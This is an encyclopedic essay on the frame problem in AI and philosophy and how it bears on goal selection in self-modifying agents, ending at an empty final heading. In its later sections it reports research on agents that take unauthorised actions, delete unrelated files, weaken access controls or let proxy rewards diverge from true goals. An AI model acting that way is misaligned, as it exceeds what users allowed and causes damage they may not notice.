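# The Frame Problem for Goal Selection in Self-Modifying AI Agents

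## The frame problem and the choice of goals

The frame problem is a difficulty in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind about how a reasoner keeps track of what matters when something changes. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in logical formulae, so that a program could work out what would be true after it acted. They had to write down each thing an action left alone as well as what it changed, a difficulty now called the logical frame problem. Philosophers later extended the name to the broader relevance problem, which is how anyone manages to think about the few things that bear on a situation without first going through all the things that do not.

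Both concern facts, but a similar difficulty arises with goals. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes and what it aims at, so it has goals as well as beliefs. An agent that can do many things could pursue many goals, and it cannot examine them all before it acts. If it can also modify itself, something has to determine which of its current goals the modified version keeps.

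### What an action leaves unchanged

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* shows how the logical problem arises. A program has two effect axioms, formulae that describe what an action brings about:

- After Paint(x, c): Colour(x, c)
- After Move(x, p): Position(x, p)

Object A starts out red and in the house. Suppose someone paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the program can derive only that A is in the garden. Although it can derive that A was blue before the move, neither axiom rules out that moving an object changes its colour.

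The obvious repair is to rule this out explicitly, with two frame axioms:

- After Move(x, p): Colour(x, c), if Colour(x, c) held before
- After Paint(x, c): Position(x, p), if Position(x, p) held before

The expected conclusion now follows, but the number of frame axioms grows with the size of the world. Each frame axiom states that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged. M actions and N properties make M × N pairs, and since most actions leave most properties unchanged, almost all of those pairs need a frame axiom. With 100 actions and 500 properties, and three properties altered by each action, the designer writes 300 effect axioms and 49,700 frame axioms.

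People seem instead to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule of thumb is called the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If a set of premises Γ entails φ, then Γ together with any further premise ψ still entails φ. With a default rule, the program should conclude from "A was blue and somebody moved it" that A is still blue, but withdraw that conclusion on learning that A landed in a pot of red paint. A programmer could add the paint pot to the rule as an exception, but the list of exceptions is endless, and the program needs to reach conclusions before anybody has thought of them all.

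Researchers therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. One early approach used McCarthy's technique of circumscription to prefer the descriptions of events in which as little as possible changes. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 how this goes wrong, using a scenario known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits a moment and fires it at a turkey called Fred. We expect two changes, that the gun becomes loaded and that Fred dies. But it is also consistent with the description that the gun becomes loaded, comes unloaded during the wait for no apparent reason, and Fred lives. Both versions contain two changes, so counting changes doesn't favor either one, and the program cannot conclude that Fred is dead.

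Ray Reiter's successor state axioms, published in 1991, are one of several ways out. The designer writes one axiom for each property F:

*F holds after action a if and only if a makes F true, or F held before a and a does not make F false.*

If F is "the gun is loaded", the gun stays loaded during the wait, because waiting does not unload a gun, and the shot kills Fred. N axioms, each listing the few actions that affect its property, replace almost M × N. They can do so because the designer, by writing "only if", asserts that the list of causes is complete.

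A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, random effects, continuous change and indirect consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry nevertheless concludes that the logical problem is more or less solved. That seems fair, although somebody still has to supply the list of causes. A designer can name everything that changes an object's colour in a small artificial domain, but nobody can do so for an ordinary building, where a robot has to find out for itself which consequences to consider.

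### What matters and what to leave out

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates the frame problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it doesn't infer that the bomb will come out too. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The designers next add a method for tagging implications as relevant or irrelevant. The new robot, R2D1, sits outside the room while the bomb ticks, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

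R2D1 fails because sorting every implication into relevant and irrelevant takes at least as long as looking at every implication. Adding facts about relevance to the program as axioms does not help either. Dennett quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's explanation that each axiom added to a deductive system permits more theorems and removes none. The program therefore derives all the useless theorems it derived before, plus new ones about their uselessness. The robot has to find what is relevant without an exhaustive search and leave most of what it knows unexamined.

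Better knowledge would not save R1D1 either. Dennett imagines the robot with perfect probabilities for every effect of its actions. It correctly assigns a probability of 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon, but it has equally precise probabilities for many irrelevant facts, such as the noise of the wheels and the absence of elephants, so it still has to find the one probability that matters before time runs out.

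Working classical AI programs mostly got by with what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy: when something changes, the program updates the records that concern the change and leaves the rest alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. The robot revises its beliefs about where the cup is and what the cupboard contains, but not its beliefs about the teapot or the temperature of the room. This takes little computation and is usually right. But if a spoon was lying in the cup, the robot now has a false belief about where the spoon is, and nothing in the strategy would make it check. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who pressed the relevance problem hardest, asked how a robot could ever be sure it had looked far enough, which he called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

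Fodor objects that a robot cannot simply consider the relevant facts and then stop, because any fact might turn out to be relevant and so nobody can mark out the relevant ones beforehand. His model is science, where evidence for a hypothesis can come from any field. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, quote his slogan for this, "our botany constrains our astronomy". By contrast, the blink reflex has no access to what people know about a trusted friend, so they blink when the friend jabs a finger towards their eyes. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, argues that perception also draws on only part of what a person knows, since optical illusions persist after one has learned that they are illusions. Higher thinking is not restricted in this way, and Fodor regards this openness as both its most characteristic and its most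 puzzling feature.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, reached the difficulty by examining Minsky's proposal that programs store descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter in it. Dreyfus (2007) points out in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that a program must first recognise which situation it is in. To do that, it needs to know which features of the scene are relevant, which requires another stored description, and so on. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes an older passage in which Dreyfus gives an example. To take two dots in a picture for eyes, a program must already take the picture for a face. To find the face, it must separate shape and hair from shadows and highlights. It can do that only if it has recognised the kind of scene in which to expect faces, and the scene needs recognising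 in turn.

Programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s avoided this regress of contexts by confining their programs to "micro-worlds", artificial settings where they had fixed the few possibly relevant features in advance. Dreyfus objects that later work does the same thing less openly. Even when robots react directly to their sensors and keep no internal model of the world, their designers have already decided what they can respond to.

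Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences they had all the information to foresee, so a robot that stops early and is sometimes wrong is doing what people do. Wheeler grants that people are limited but doubts that the limits explain much. If a system cuts its search short by a fixed rule that ignores context, there is no reason to expect the cut to separate the relevant from the irrelevant. If the rule does take account of context, the system needs some way to interpret that context, which raises the same problem again.

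Other philosophers think that Dennett and Fodor exaggerated the problem from the start. Eric Lormand argues in *Framing the frame problem* (1990) that their puzzles only superficially resemble the frame problem of AI, and that slight variations on familiar programming techniques solve them. Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, sketches a mind built from specialised modules. Sentences of natural language combine the modules' outputs, a generator produces new suppositions, and principles taken from the way people assess testimony select among these suppositions. He thinks a machine could run such a design in reasonable time. Dietrich and Fields argue that no physical system, including the brain, could meet Fodor's ideal of bringing a properly chosen sample of everything relevant to bear on every belief, so human intelligence cannot consist in meeting it.

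The replies weaken the idea that machines can't determine what is relevant, since people are physical systems and can judge relevance well enough to make tea. Much of the problem's force also came from a picture of the mind as a store of explicit sentences. Many researchers have since given up that picture, though some argue that the problem arises for neural networks as well. Even so, any agent with limited time ignores most things, something in its construction determines which things, and a designer who wants to predict the agent has to know what that something is. Whether an algorithm could determine relevance in general is a further dispute, which depends on an argument from undecidability.

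Fodor also objects to the law of inertia, which rests on the observation that most actions leave most properties unchanged. He argues that this depends on which properties one counts. He defines a particle as a "fridgeon" at any moment when his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge changes every particle in the universe. One short logical formula can express this whole change, but "most things stay the same" is true only relative to a sensible ontology, meaning the objects and properties an agent uses to describe the world. It is hard to say what principle excludes fridgeons from such an ontology. Nelson Goodman had raised the same problem for prediction with the invented colour "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it, so every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue.

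### From beliefs to goals

Most formulations of the relevance problem concern which beliefs a robot should revise after acting. Wheeler finds this too narrow, since the right action depends on context as much as the right belief does. He also separates an agent's task of acting flexibly within a context from its task of coping with new contexts, whose number is open-ended. Designers can partly achieve the first with special-purpose responses. The second is harder, and it is the one that matters for an agent whose abilities grow.

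The examples so far involve choosing actions for a goal that somebody has already supplied, and that goal does much to determine which consequences are relevant. In the tea-cup example, a robot making tea needs to notice that the cup is now where the teapot can reach it, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to notice the patch of shelf where the cup was standing. Fodor similarly remarks that a chess player's moves depend on whether the player is trying to win, trying to lose or just fooling around. An agent that is still choosing its goal cannot use that goal to decide what is relevant. It needs another guide, perhaps a more general goal, a habit or a restriction the designer put in. None of the classical authors states this conclusion explicitly. It extends what they say, and it needs a few definitions.

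A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal, as someone who wants to visit a friend wants a train ticket. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When an agent is unsure what an action *a* will lead to, it can multiply the utility *U* of each possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome and add up the results:

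*EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)*

It then takes the action with the highest total, called the action's expected utility. An agent can have goals without explicitly containing such a function, but the function is a convenient way to state the agent's goals exactly. Self-modification is a change an agent makes to its own program, learned parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tools or goals. Examples range from saving a new routine for later use to rewriting the code the agent uses to evaluate outcomes.

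Suppose designers build a robot for a chemistry laboratory and give it the final goal of supplying the chemists with accurate measurements. At first it can only weigh powders and carry trays, but over some months it learns to pour liquids, operate a spectrometer (an instrument that identifies substances by the light they absorb or emit) and write new routines for its own arm. Dietrich and Fields observe that one can view the frame problem from outside, as the designer's problem, or from inside, as the system's own. The choice of the robot's goals can be viewed in the same two ways. While the robot can only weigh and carry, its designers can write out every goal it will need. Once it acquires skills they did not foresee, it has to choose some of its goals itself.

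Three questions then need answers: which possible goals the robot considers at all (the admission question), which of those it pursues first (the ranking question), and which of its existing goals should survive a change in the robot (the persistence question). These labels are this reference's own. The literature has no standard formulation of a frame problem for goals, although Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have brought the frame problem into the debate over whether an intelligent agent would revise its final goals.

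The first step is admission, which determines the goals the robot considers at all. It is easy to overlook because excluded goals leave no trace. With its new skills, the robot could aim to recalibrate the balance, but it could also aim to test the tap water, arrange the solvents by colour or fill every beaker to the same height. The goals it can represent and could adopt make up its goal space. Suppose the robot describes the laboratory by 20 yes-or-no conditions, and each goal specifies whether it wants each condition true, wants it false or does not care. That gives 3 to the power of 20 possible goals, about 3.5 billion, and almost all of them are pointless. A robot that inspected them one at a time to establish this would fail as R2D1 did, by spending its time ruling out irrelevant possibilities instead of acting.

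Suppose a few goals get through: finishing today's batch of samples, recalibrating the balance, and practising with the pipette. The robot has only one arm, so it must choose which to start with. It could rank them by the expected utility of starting with each, but it would first have to decide which consequences to trace and how far to trace them. The goals interact, since finishing the batch first will produce wrong measurements if the balance has drifted. The benefits of pipette practice take weeks to appear, and depend on the chemists still wanting liquids measured. The relevance problem therefore recurs inside the calculation, and an exact utility function does not solve it, just as exact probabilities did not solve it for R1D1.

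The persistence question arises each time the robot changes. Before it could use the spectrometer, it identified substances with paper strips that change colour, and one of its instrumental goals was to keep the strips in stock. It can probably drop that goal now, or keep it as a precaution. It presumably should not drop the goal of accurate measurement. Reiter's axiom can be adapted to goals: the agent holds a goal after a change if and only if the change gives it reason to adopt the goal, or it held the goal before and the change gives it no reason to drop it. This rule is easy to state, but we are again missing a list, here of what counts as a reason to drop a goal.

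An instrumental goal can be tested by checking whether it still serves the goal it was adopted for. Testing every instrumental goal after every new routine would be slow. A sleeping-dog strategy would test only the goals with an obvious connection to the change, so the robot would stop ordering strips but might go on for years ordering the solution it used to wet them. The test does not apply to a final goal, because a final goal does not serve any further goal.

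The fridgeon problem also arises for goals. Learning to use the spectrometer does not change the robot's goal if that goal is described as "measure whatever the chemists ask for", but if it is described as "make use of every instrument the robot can operate", each new skill changes what the goal requires. Both descriptions may fit everything the robot did in its first month. A designer who asks for the robot's goals to stay the same has therefore not specified what should stay the same, and the robot's past behaviour may not settle it.

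The comparison between goals and beliefs fails in one respect, which makes the persistence question harder. An agent tends to discover its false beliefs. Dennett suggests that a properly designed robot would be surprised to find the beer glass glued to the shelf, and the robot that lost track of the spoon can go and look for it. But a robot that had mistakenly dropped a final goal would judge its situation by its remaining goals, and might find nothing wrong. It could notice, as the chemists might, that the measurements had stopped and still have no reason to mind.

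## How self-improvement enlarges the problem

If the laboratory robot's abilities never changed, its designers could watch which goals it considered, chose and kept, correct the mistakes, and eventually leave it alone. Self-improvement can undo that work by giving the agent more actions, letting it represent more properties, extending its reach in time, or changing the part of it that judges relevance. The groupings and counts below are this report's own illustrations unless attributed to a named source.

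### More actions

Suppose the robot has 10 actions and tracks 100 properties of the laboratory. Any action might affect any property, so it has up to 1,000 pairs to check. If it learns 10 more actions and 100 more properties, it has up to 4,000. Some of the new pairs combine an old action with a new property. For instance, the robot has always carried trays past the spectrometer, but it can only now detect that the vibration disturbs the readings.

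Most mathematical models of agents fix the sets of actions and observations once and for all. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, lets them grow. At time step *i* the agent has a set of possible actions *Aᵢ* and a set of possible observations *Oᵢ*, and two functions link each step to the one before:

*αᵢ : Aᵢ₋₁ → Aᵢ* and *ωᵢ : Oᵢ₋₁ → Oᵢ*

Both functions are injections, meaning that they map different old items to different new ones. The new sets can be larger than the old ones, but no old action disappears and no two merge. The agent can therefore rewrite its whole history in its current vocabulary, and after it learns to pour, it can still use what it learned when it could only weigh and carry.

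An injection preserves an action's identity but not necessarily its effects. Swinging the arm to the left was safe when the arm was short, but with a longer arm the same movement sweeps beakers off the shelf. So the robot may have to check some of the original 1,000 pairs again, as well as the 3,000 new ones.

There is some experimental evidence that extra actions can do harm even when the goal stays the same. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compares the proxy reward, which an agent learns to maximise, with the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted. It reports that giving agents finer control in a traffic simulation left the proxy reward roughly constant while the true reward fell, so monitoring only the proxy would not have revealed the decline.

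### More properties

The earlier count of goals let the robot want each of 20 conditions true, want it false or leave it open. The same method works for any number of properties *N*. One combination leaves everything open and so is not a goal, which gives:

*number of goals = 3ᴺ − 1*

For 10 properties this is 59,048 goals, and for 20 it is 3,486,784,400. Each new property roughly triples the number.

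Leaving a property unspecified in a goal means treating it as irrelevant, which may be harmless only as long as the agent cannot change that property. Suppose the robot's goal is to finish the day's measurements by five o'clock, and it does not specify whether the ventilation must stay on. This does not matter while the robot can only weigh and carry. But if the robot gains access to the building controls while its goal stays the same, it may discover that the draught from the extractor fans disturbs the balance, and that it can finish sooner by switching them off.

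*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption. The paper adds in a footnote that this seems related to the frame problem. The designer of a goal faces much the same list as someone writing frame axioms, since most of what the designer must specify is what the agent should leave alone.

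One response is to copy the law of inertia and tell the agent to change as little as possible. Amodei and colleagues point out several difficulties with this:

- If the penalty is for any departure from the initial state, the agent will also try to stop changes that other people or natural processes bring about.
- If the comparison is with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, somebody has to define "nothing", and suddenly stopping is not harmless when the agent is carrying a heavy box.
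- The size of a change depends on how the agent describes the world. A spinning fan may count as a constant environment or as one that is always changing, which is Fodor's fridgeon difficulty in a more ordinary form.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who wants more of each of *L* attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. The attributes compete for limited resources. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

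The minimum might be tolerable, but a second theorem gives conditions under which the human's utility falls below any chosen level. Roughly, the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough, and gains in the mentioned attributes must be unable to compensate indefinitely for those losses. The model also assumes that the robot optimises its goal completely. A robot that can only weigh and carry is far from doing that, but each new ability may bring it closer.

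Current AI agents already cause damage of this kind. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for language models that write and run code, uses the term "harmful success" for when an agent completes an ordinary request but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The user sees that the task succeeded and has little reason to look for the damage.

### A longer reach in time

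An agent with 10 actions can choose from 100,000 five-step sequences and 10 billion ten-step sequences. Looking further ahead also adds goals, because a goal can specify different conditions for different times. Ten properties at two times make 20 conditions, so the robot is back to about 3.5 billion goals without having learned any new property. Some of these goals are worth having. A robot has no reason to consider practising with the pipette if it plans only an hour ahead, but it does if it plans a month ahead.

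The agent will also make new observations in the future. It could decide in advance how to react to each possible observation by choosing a complete rule that assigns an action to every one, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that there are far more such rules than actions. With 10 possible observations and 10 actions, there are 10 billion rules. The problem is worse for an agent that expects to improve, because the smaller, earlier agent would have to search through these rules on behalf of the larger, later one.

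People avoid most of this work by planning in outline. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone visiting a new city plans the driving route beforehand but not the individual steps. The visitor leaves the details to a later self, who will know more and will also have to judge which details matter.

### A change in what judges relevance

With more actions, properties and time to consider, the agent has to apply its existing judgement to more cases. Self-modification can also change that judgement, and the agent has to use its current judgement to decide whether to make the change.

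Hibbard explains why an ordinary calculation of expected value cannot handle this. To evaluate an action *a* after a history *h*, the agent considers each observation *o* that might follow:

*v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)*

Here *ρ* is the agent's present estimate of each observation's probability, and *v* is the value of a history. The agent repeats the calculation for later steps with its present estimates and sets of actions and observations. An upgrade would improve the estimates and enlarge the sets, so the calculation misses much of the upgrade's benefit. The agent cannot simulate its improved self because it lacks the computing resources that the improved self would have.

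As a remedy, Hibbard proposes that the agent learn a model of itself from its record of past actions and the value that followed, and use it to predict what further improvements would bring. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose playing strength rises with search depth regularly enough that one can predict how well a stronger program will play before anyone builds it. Since a new agent has no record of upgrades, Hibbard suggests a training stage in which designers force various self-improvements on it so that it can learn their effects.

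From this, the robot could learn that more memory is usually worth having, but not which goals it will take seriously afterwards. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar gap between an agent and a more capable successor, which must decide what to do in situations the first agent cannot understand. They treat an agent that learns and grows over time as facing fundamentally the same problem. Before it has the spectrometer, the robot could write rules about which goals its improved version may consider, but the rules could mention only things it can already represent, so they could not cover a contaminant that only the spectrometer reveals. For such cases the robot would have to trust its improved version's judgement, which raises further difficulties.

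### Why greater ability may also help

Having many possible goals does not necessarily make it hard to choose one. The robot could choose among 3.5 billion goals in 20 decisions, by deciding whether each of its 20 properties should be true, should be false or does not matter. A twenty-first property would triple the number of goals but add only one decision. The robot never needs to examine most of the goals, just as a person choosing dinner never considers most of the possible combinations of ingredients.

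The shortcut works to the extent that the robot can assess each property separately. Whether the ventilation matters depends on which chemicals are on the bench, and Fodor argued that such dependencies can exist between any two subjects. Still, a more capable agent may know more about which dependencies are common. New skills also tend to come with information about their use. Somebody who learns to operate a spectrometer normally learns what chemists use it for, and does not have to work through every purpose it might serve.

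Good indexing helps too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search engine that can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin", among several billion, in a fraction of a second. A large store of information therefore need not make a reasoner slow. The entry adds that this does not answer the harder question of how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant in the first place.

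A reasoner does not have to stop at the right point every time. McDermott's defence of robots that stop reasoning early fits the theory of bounded rationality, associated with the economist Herbert Simon, in which the standard for a reasoner is how well it uses limited time and memory. The theory does not determine when to stop, but an agent that improves can at least learn from times when it stopped too soon, if it finds out about them.

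The disagreement is about whether the agent's judgement of relevance improves faster than its goal space grows. The improvement required depends on how the agent judges relevance. An agent that misjudges 1% of action-property pairs makes 10 mistakes among 1,000 pairs and 40 among 4,000, so it must cut its error rate to 0.25% to make no more mistakes than before, which seems achievable. If it had to judge every goal separately, it would need to cut its error rate to a third of its previous level for each new property, which it could hardly keep up for long.

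No experiment measures this directly for goals, but several measure how well language models pick the relevant skill from a growing library. A skill here is a written procedure with a short description. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted the results with this formula, where *S* is the number of skills:

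*accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (S/κ)ᵞ)*

The constant *α* is the accuracy with few skills, *κ* is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and *γ* sets how steeply it falls. Accuracy depends on the library size *S* only through the ratio *S/κ*, so an upgrade that doubles the library lowers accuracy unless it also doubles *κ*. The fitted *κ* was lower for the stronger model, GPT-4o, than for GPT-4o-mini (about 84 against 92), though Li notes that the difference may be an artefact of fitting so few data points.

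Similarity between skills also caused errors. Both models were always right with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy dropped by 18 to 30% when the 20 consisted of pairs with similar descriptions. With large libraries, choosing a group of skills first and then a skill within it raised accuracy from about 45% to about 84% for GPT-4o-mini and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, likewise finds that unstructured lists often fail at moderate sizes and that better-organised retrieval works with many more skills. So an agent may be able to keep up with a growing library by reorganising what it knows, even if its individual judgements don't improve.

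Newer models do better on larger skill libraries, but not in every respect. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. Performance dropped between 1 and 10 skills, most of all for weaker models, and then changed little. When models failed, they had usually not opened any skill, which resembles a failure of admission more than one of ranking. The paper also included 53 tasks that sounded related to a skill but did not need it. The models that were best at using skills tended to be worse at leaving them alone on these tasks, although the models behaved alike on 44 of them. A model that gets better at noticing relevant skills therefore does not necessarily get better at ignoring irrelevant ones.

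Success at a task is also a poor guide to how well an agent judges what to leave alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model took an action nobody had authorised, such as contacting the wrong person, and this rate rose to 38.8% when the request was ambiguous. Models with similar completion rates differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they took unauthorised actions. To find out whether an agent's judgement has kept pace with its abilities, evaluators therefore have to test its judgement separately.

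## Whether an algorithm can decide what is relevant

Better models or better-organised libraries might reduce the errors about relevance that the models made in those tests, but some authors think there is a limit that no improvement could remove. One argument, from the theory of computation, is that no algorithm can solve the frame problem in an open environment. Another, from biology, is that algorithms cannot work out what matters, or set their own goals, because nothing matters to them. An agent that rewrites its own program is still running an algorithm, so either argument, if sound, would apply to it however many times it upgraded itself.

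### Problems that no program can solve

A program that counts up from 1 until it reaches 100 eventually stops, but one that counts up from 1 until it reaches 0 runs forever. The halting problem is to write a program that takes any program and any input, and correctly reports whether that program eventually stops when it runs on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write one.

Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program *p* and uses H to check whether *p* stops when its input is its own text. D runs for ever if H reports that *p* stops, and stops if H reports that *p* runs for ever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H reports about it. H is wrong in either case, so it cannot exist.

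Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable. An undecidable problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single program can answer correctly in every case. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* points out that one working program is enough to show that a problem is decidable, but showing that it is undecidable requires ruling out every possible program. A single question is never undecidable in this sense, because either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

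Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends Turing's result to every property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack, such as sorting lists correctly. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. A general test for sorting programs, for example, would solve the halting problem. Given any program *a* and input *i*, one can write a new program that first runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then sorts whatever list it was given. The new program sorts lists correctly if and only if *a* stops on *i*.

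### The frame problem as a halting problem

Dietrich and Fields (2020), in *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, consider a finite agent *A* in an environment *E* that is larger than it is. The agent can use only part of its memory to represent the environment, so it cannot represent all of it. They split the environment into a part *E_A* that the agent observes and a part *E_U* that it does not, with no overlap:

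*E = E_A ⊔ E_U*

The agent can only infer what is in *E_U*, and it can test its inferences only through effects on *E_A*. The laboratory robot may infer that there is a water pipe inside the wall, but it can check this only by seeing whether water comes out of the tap. The wall may also contain things the robot has never thought of. Dietrich and Fields accept that a program can solve the frame problem by enumeration when somebody has fixed a finite list of objects and properties in advance. Their theorem concerns open environments, for which nobody has such a list.

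They then restate the frame problem as one of prediction. The agent must predict its own next state from its current observations, its models of both parts of the environment and a complete copy of its own program, which they generously assume it has. Its next state depends on what it observes next, which depends on *E_A*. Because *E_U* can affect *E_A*, the agent needs a theory of *E_U*, which it cannot see.

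Let *a* be the algorithm that generates the next state of the agent and environment together, and let *i* be their complete present state. The proof that the frame problem and the halting problem are equally hard has two directions:

- **From the frame problem to the halting problem.** Suppose the agent cannot work out the next state of its environment. Then it cannot deduce *a* or *i*. Dietrich and Fields conclude that it cannot build a program *f(a, i)* that reports whether *a* halts on *i*, or recognise such a program if it came across one.
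- **From the halting problem to the frame problem.** Suppose no program solves the halting problem. Then, they argue, the agent cannot deduce that its own next state is not a halting state, even if somebody gives it all of *i*. If it cannot predict its own next state, it cannot predict the environment's either.

They also give a version based on Rice's theorem. Let *S* be the set of programs that, given an action in an open environment, compute every object-property pair that needs updating. They equate the frame problem with deciding whether an arbitrary program belongs to *S*, which no algorithm can do according to the theorem.

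Dietrich and Fields conclude that every solution to the frame problem is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that can fail unpredictably. They extend this conclusion to people, citing climate change, antibiotic resistance and the Covid-19 pandemic as results of failing to anticipate side effects.

### Hidden facts and missing algorithms

The proof appears to have drawn no published rebuttal, but standard computability theory gives several reasons to doubt it. No general method solves the halting problem, even given the full text of the program and its full input. In Dietrich and Fields's version of the frame problem, by contrast, the agent lacks part of the input. A robot that cannot lift a cup cannot tell whether the coin under it shows heads, but that does not make the question undecidable in Turing's sense.

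Two problems are equivalent in computability theory if a device that solved either one would make it possible to solve the other. The halting problem and the robot's incomplete knowledge of its surroundings look like separate limits by this test. A robot with a device that solved the halting problem would still not know that the pipe in the wall was about to leak, and being able to see through every wall would not help it solve the halting problem.

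The individual steps have the same problem. In the first direction, the program *f* receives *a* and *i* as inputs, so its programmer doesn't need to know them in advance, just as someone can write a program that tests whether a number is even without knowing which number will be entered. In the second direction, an agent that has *a* and all of *i* can find out whether the next state is a halting state by running *a* for one step, whereas the halting problem is hard because there is no limit on the number of steps.

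The agent in the proof is also finite. A machine with *b* bits of memory has 2ᵇ possible states. If it follows fixed rules, takes no further input and has run for more than 2ᵇ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop for ever. A larger machine could therefore determine whether it halts. With only 300 bits, this could take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, so the method is useless in practice, but because of time rather than undecidability. Dietrich and Fields had argued earlier that the frame problem is intractable because solving it takes too long, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend.

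A sounder argument connects the two problems. Suppose the robot's bench holds a computer with unlimited memory that lights a lamp when its program finishes. A robot that could tell, for any program, whether pressing the start button would ever light the lamp would have solved the halting problem. So no robot can foresee every eventual side effect of its actions in every possible environment, even with complete information. This argument applies only when there is no time limit. Whether the lamp will light within an hour is decidable by running the program for an hour's worth of steps, though the answer may not come before the lamp lights.

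Fields and Glazebrook (2023) later restated the result in *Separability, Contextuality, and the Quantum Frame Problem*. They infer from the halting problem that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary agent's solution to the frame problem halts for an arbitrary action. That is true of arbitrary agents, but a designer builds a particular one and can use a timer to make it halt. Fields and Glazebrook also argue that no finite system can establish that all the effects of its actions stay within one part of its environment, because finite observations cannot reveal all the quantum correlations between the parts. If they are right, the laboratory robot could never prove that its work affects nothing outside the laboratory. This is again a limit on what an agent can observe, not on what it can compute from its observations.

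The version based on Rice's theorem has a different weakness. The difficulty of recognising members of *S* does not show that *S* is empty. No algorithm can pick out all the correct sorting programs, yet correct sorting programs exist, and programmers have proved some of them correct. The argument even requires *S* to have members, because if no program solved the frame problem, "no" would be the right answer for every program, and membership of *S* would be decidable. Dietrich and Fields introduce this version by supposing that programs that solve the frame problem exist.

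Rice's theorem implies that a self-modifying agent cannot have a test that correctly sorts all its possible successors into those that judge relevance well and those that do not. It could accept only successors that it can prove satisfactory, but it would then reject some good ones because it cannot prove that they are good.

### Whether rules of thumb are enough

If people also rely on heuristics, as Dietrich and Fields maintain, then their theorem does not distinguish people from machines. The important questions for a designer are then how often the heuristics fail, how much damage the failures do and whether anybody notices.

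One branch of learning theory starts from this weaker standard. In PAC-semantics ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), a rule φ does not have to hold in every situation. It only has to hold in most of the situations *x* that a source *D* produces:

*Pr[φ(x) is true] ≥ 1 − ε*

Here ε is the highest acceptable rate of exceptions. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) applies this standard to the frame problem. It argues that successor state axioms fully capture only toy domains, where a designer can list every cause. A program that learns "a moved object keeps its colour" as a rule with rare exceptions does not need a list of what causes those exceptions, such as paint pots.

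Small error rates can add up. If a conclusion depends on 10 rules, each with an exception rate of at most 0.1%, it fails in at most 1% of situations. With 1,000 such rules, that upper limit rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. The rates also apply only to situations from the same source as those the program learned from. An agent that gains a new ability, such as pouring liquids, will meet situations absent from its earlier experience, such as spills, so its old error rates may no longer hold.

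Learned heuristics also work better for predictions than for goals. The robot can correct a rule when its prediction fails, but nothing alerts it when its heuristics exclude a goal.

### Small worlds and large worlds

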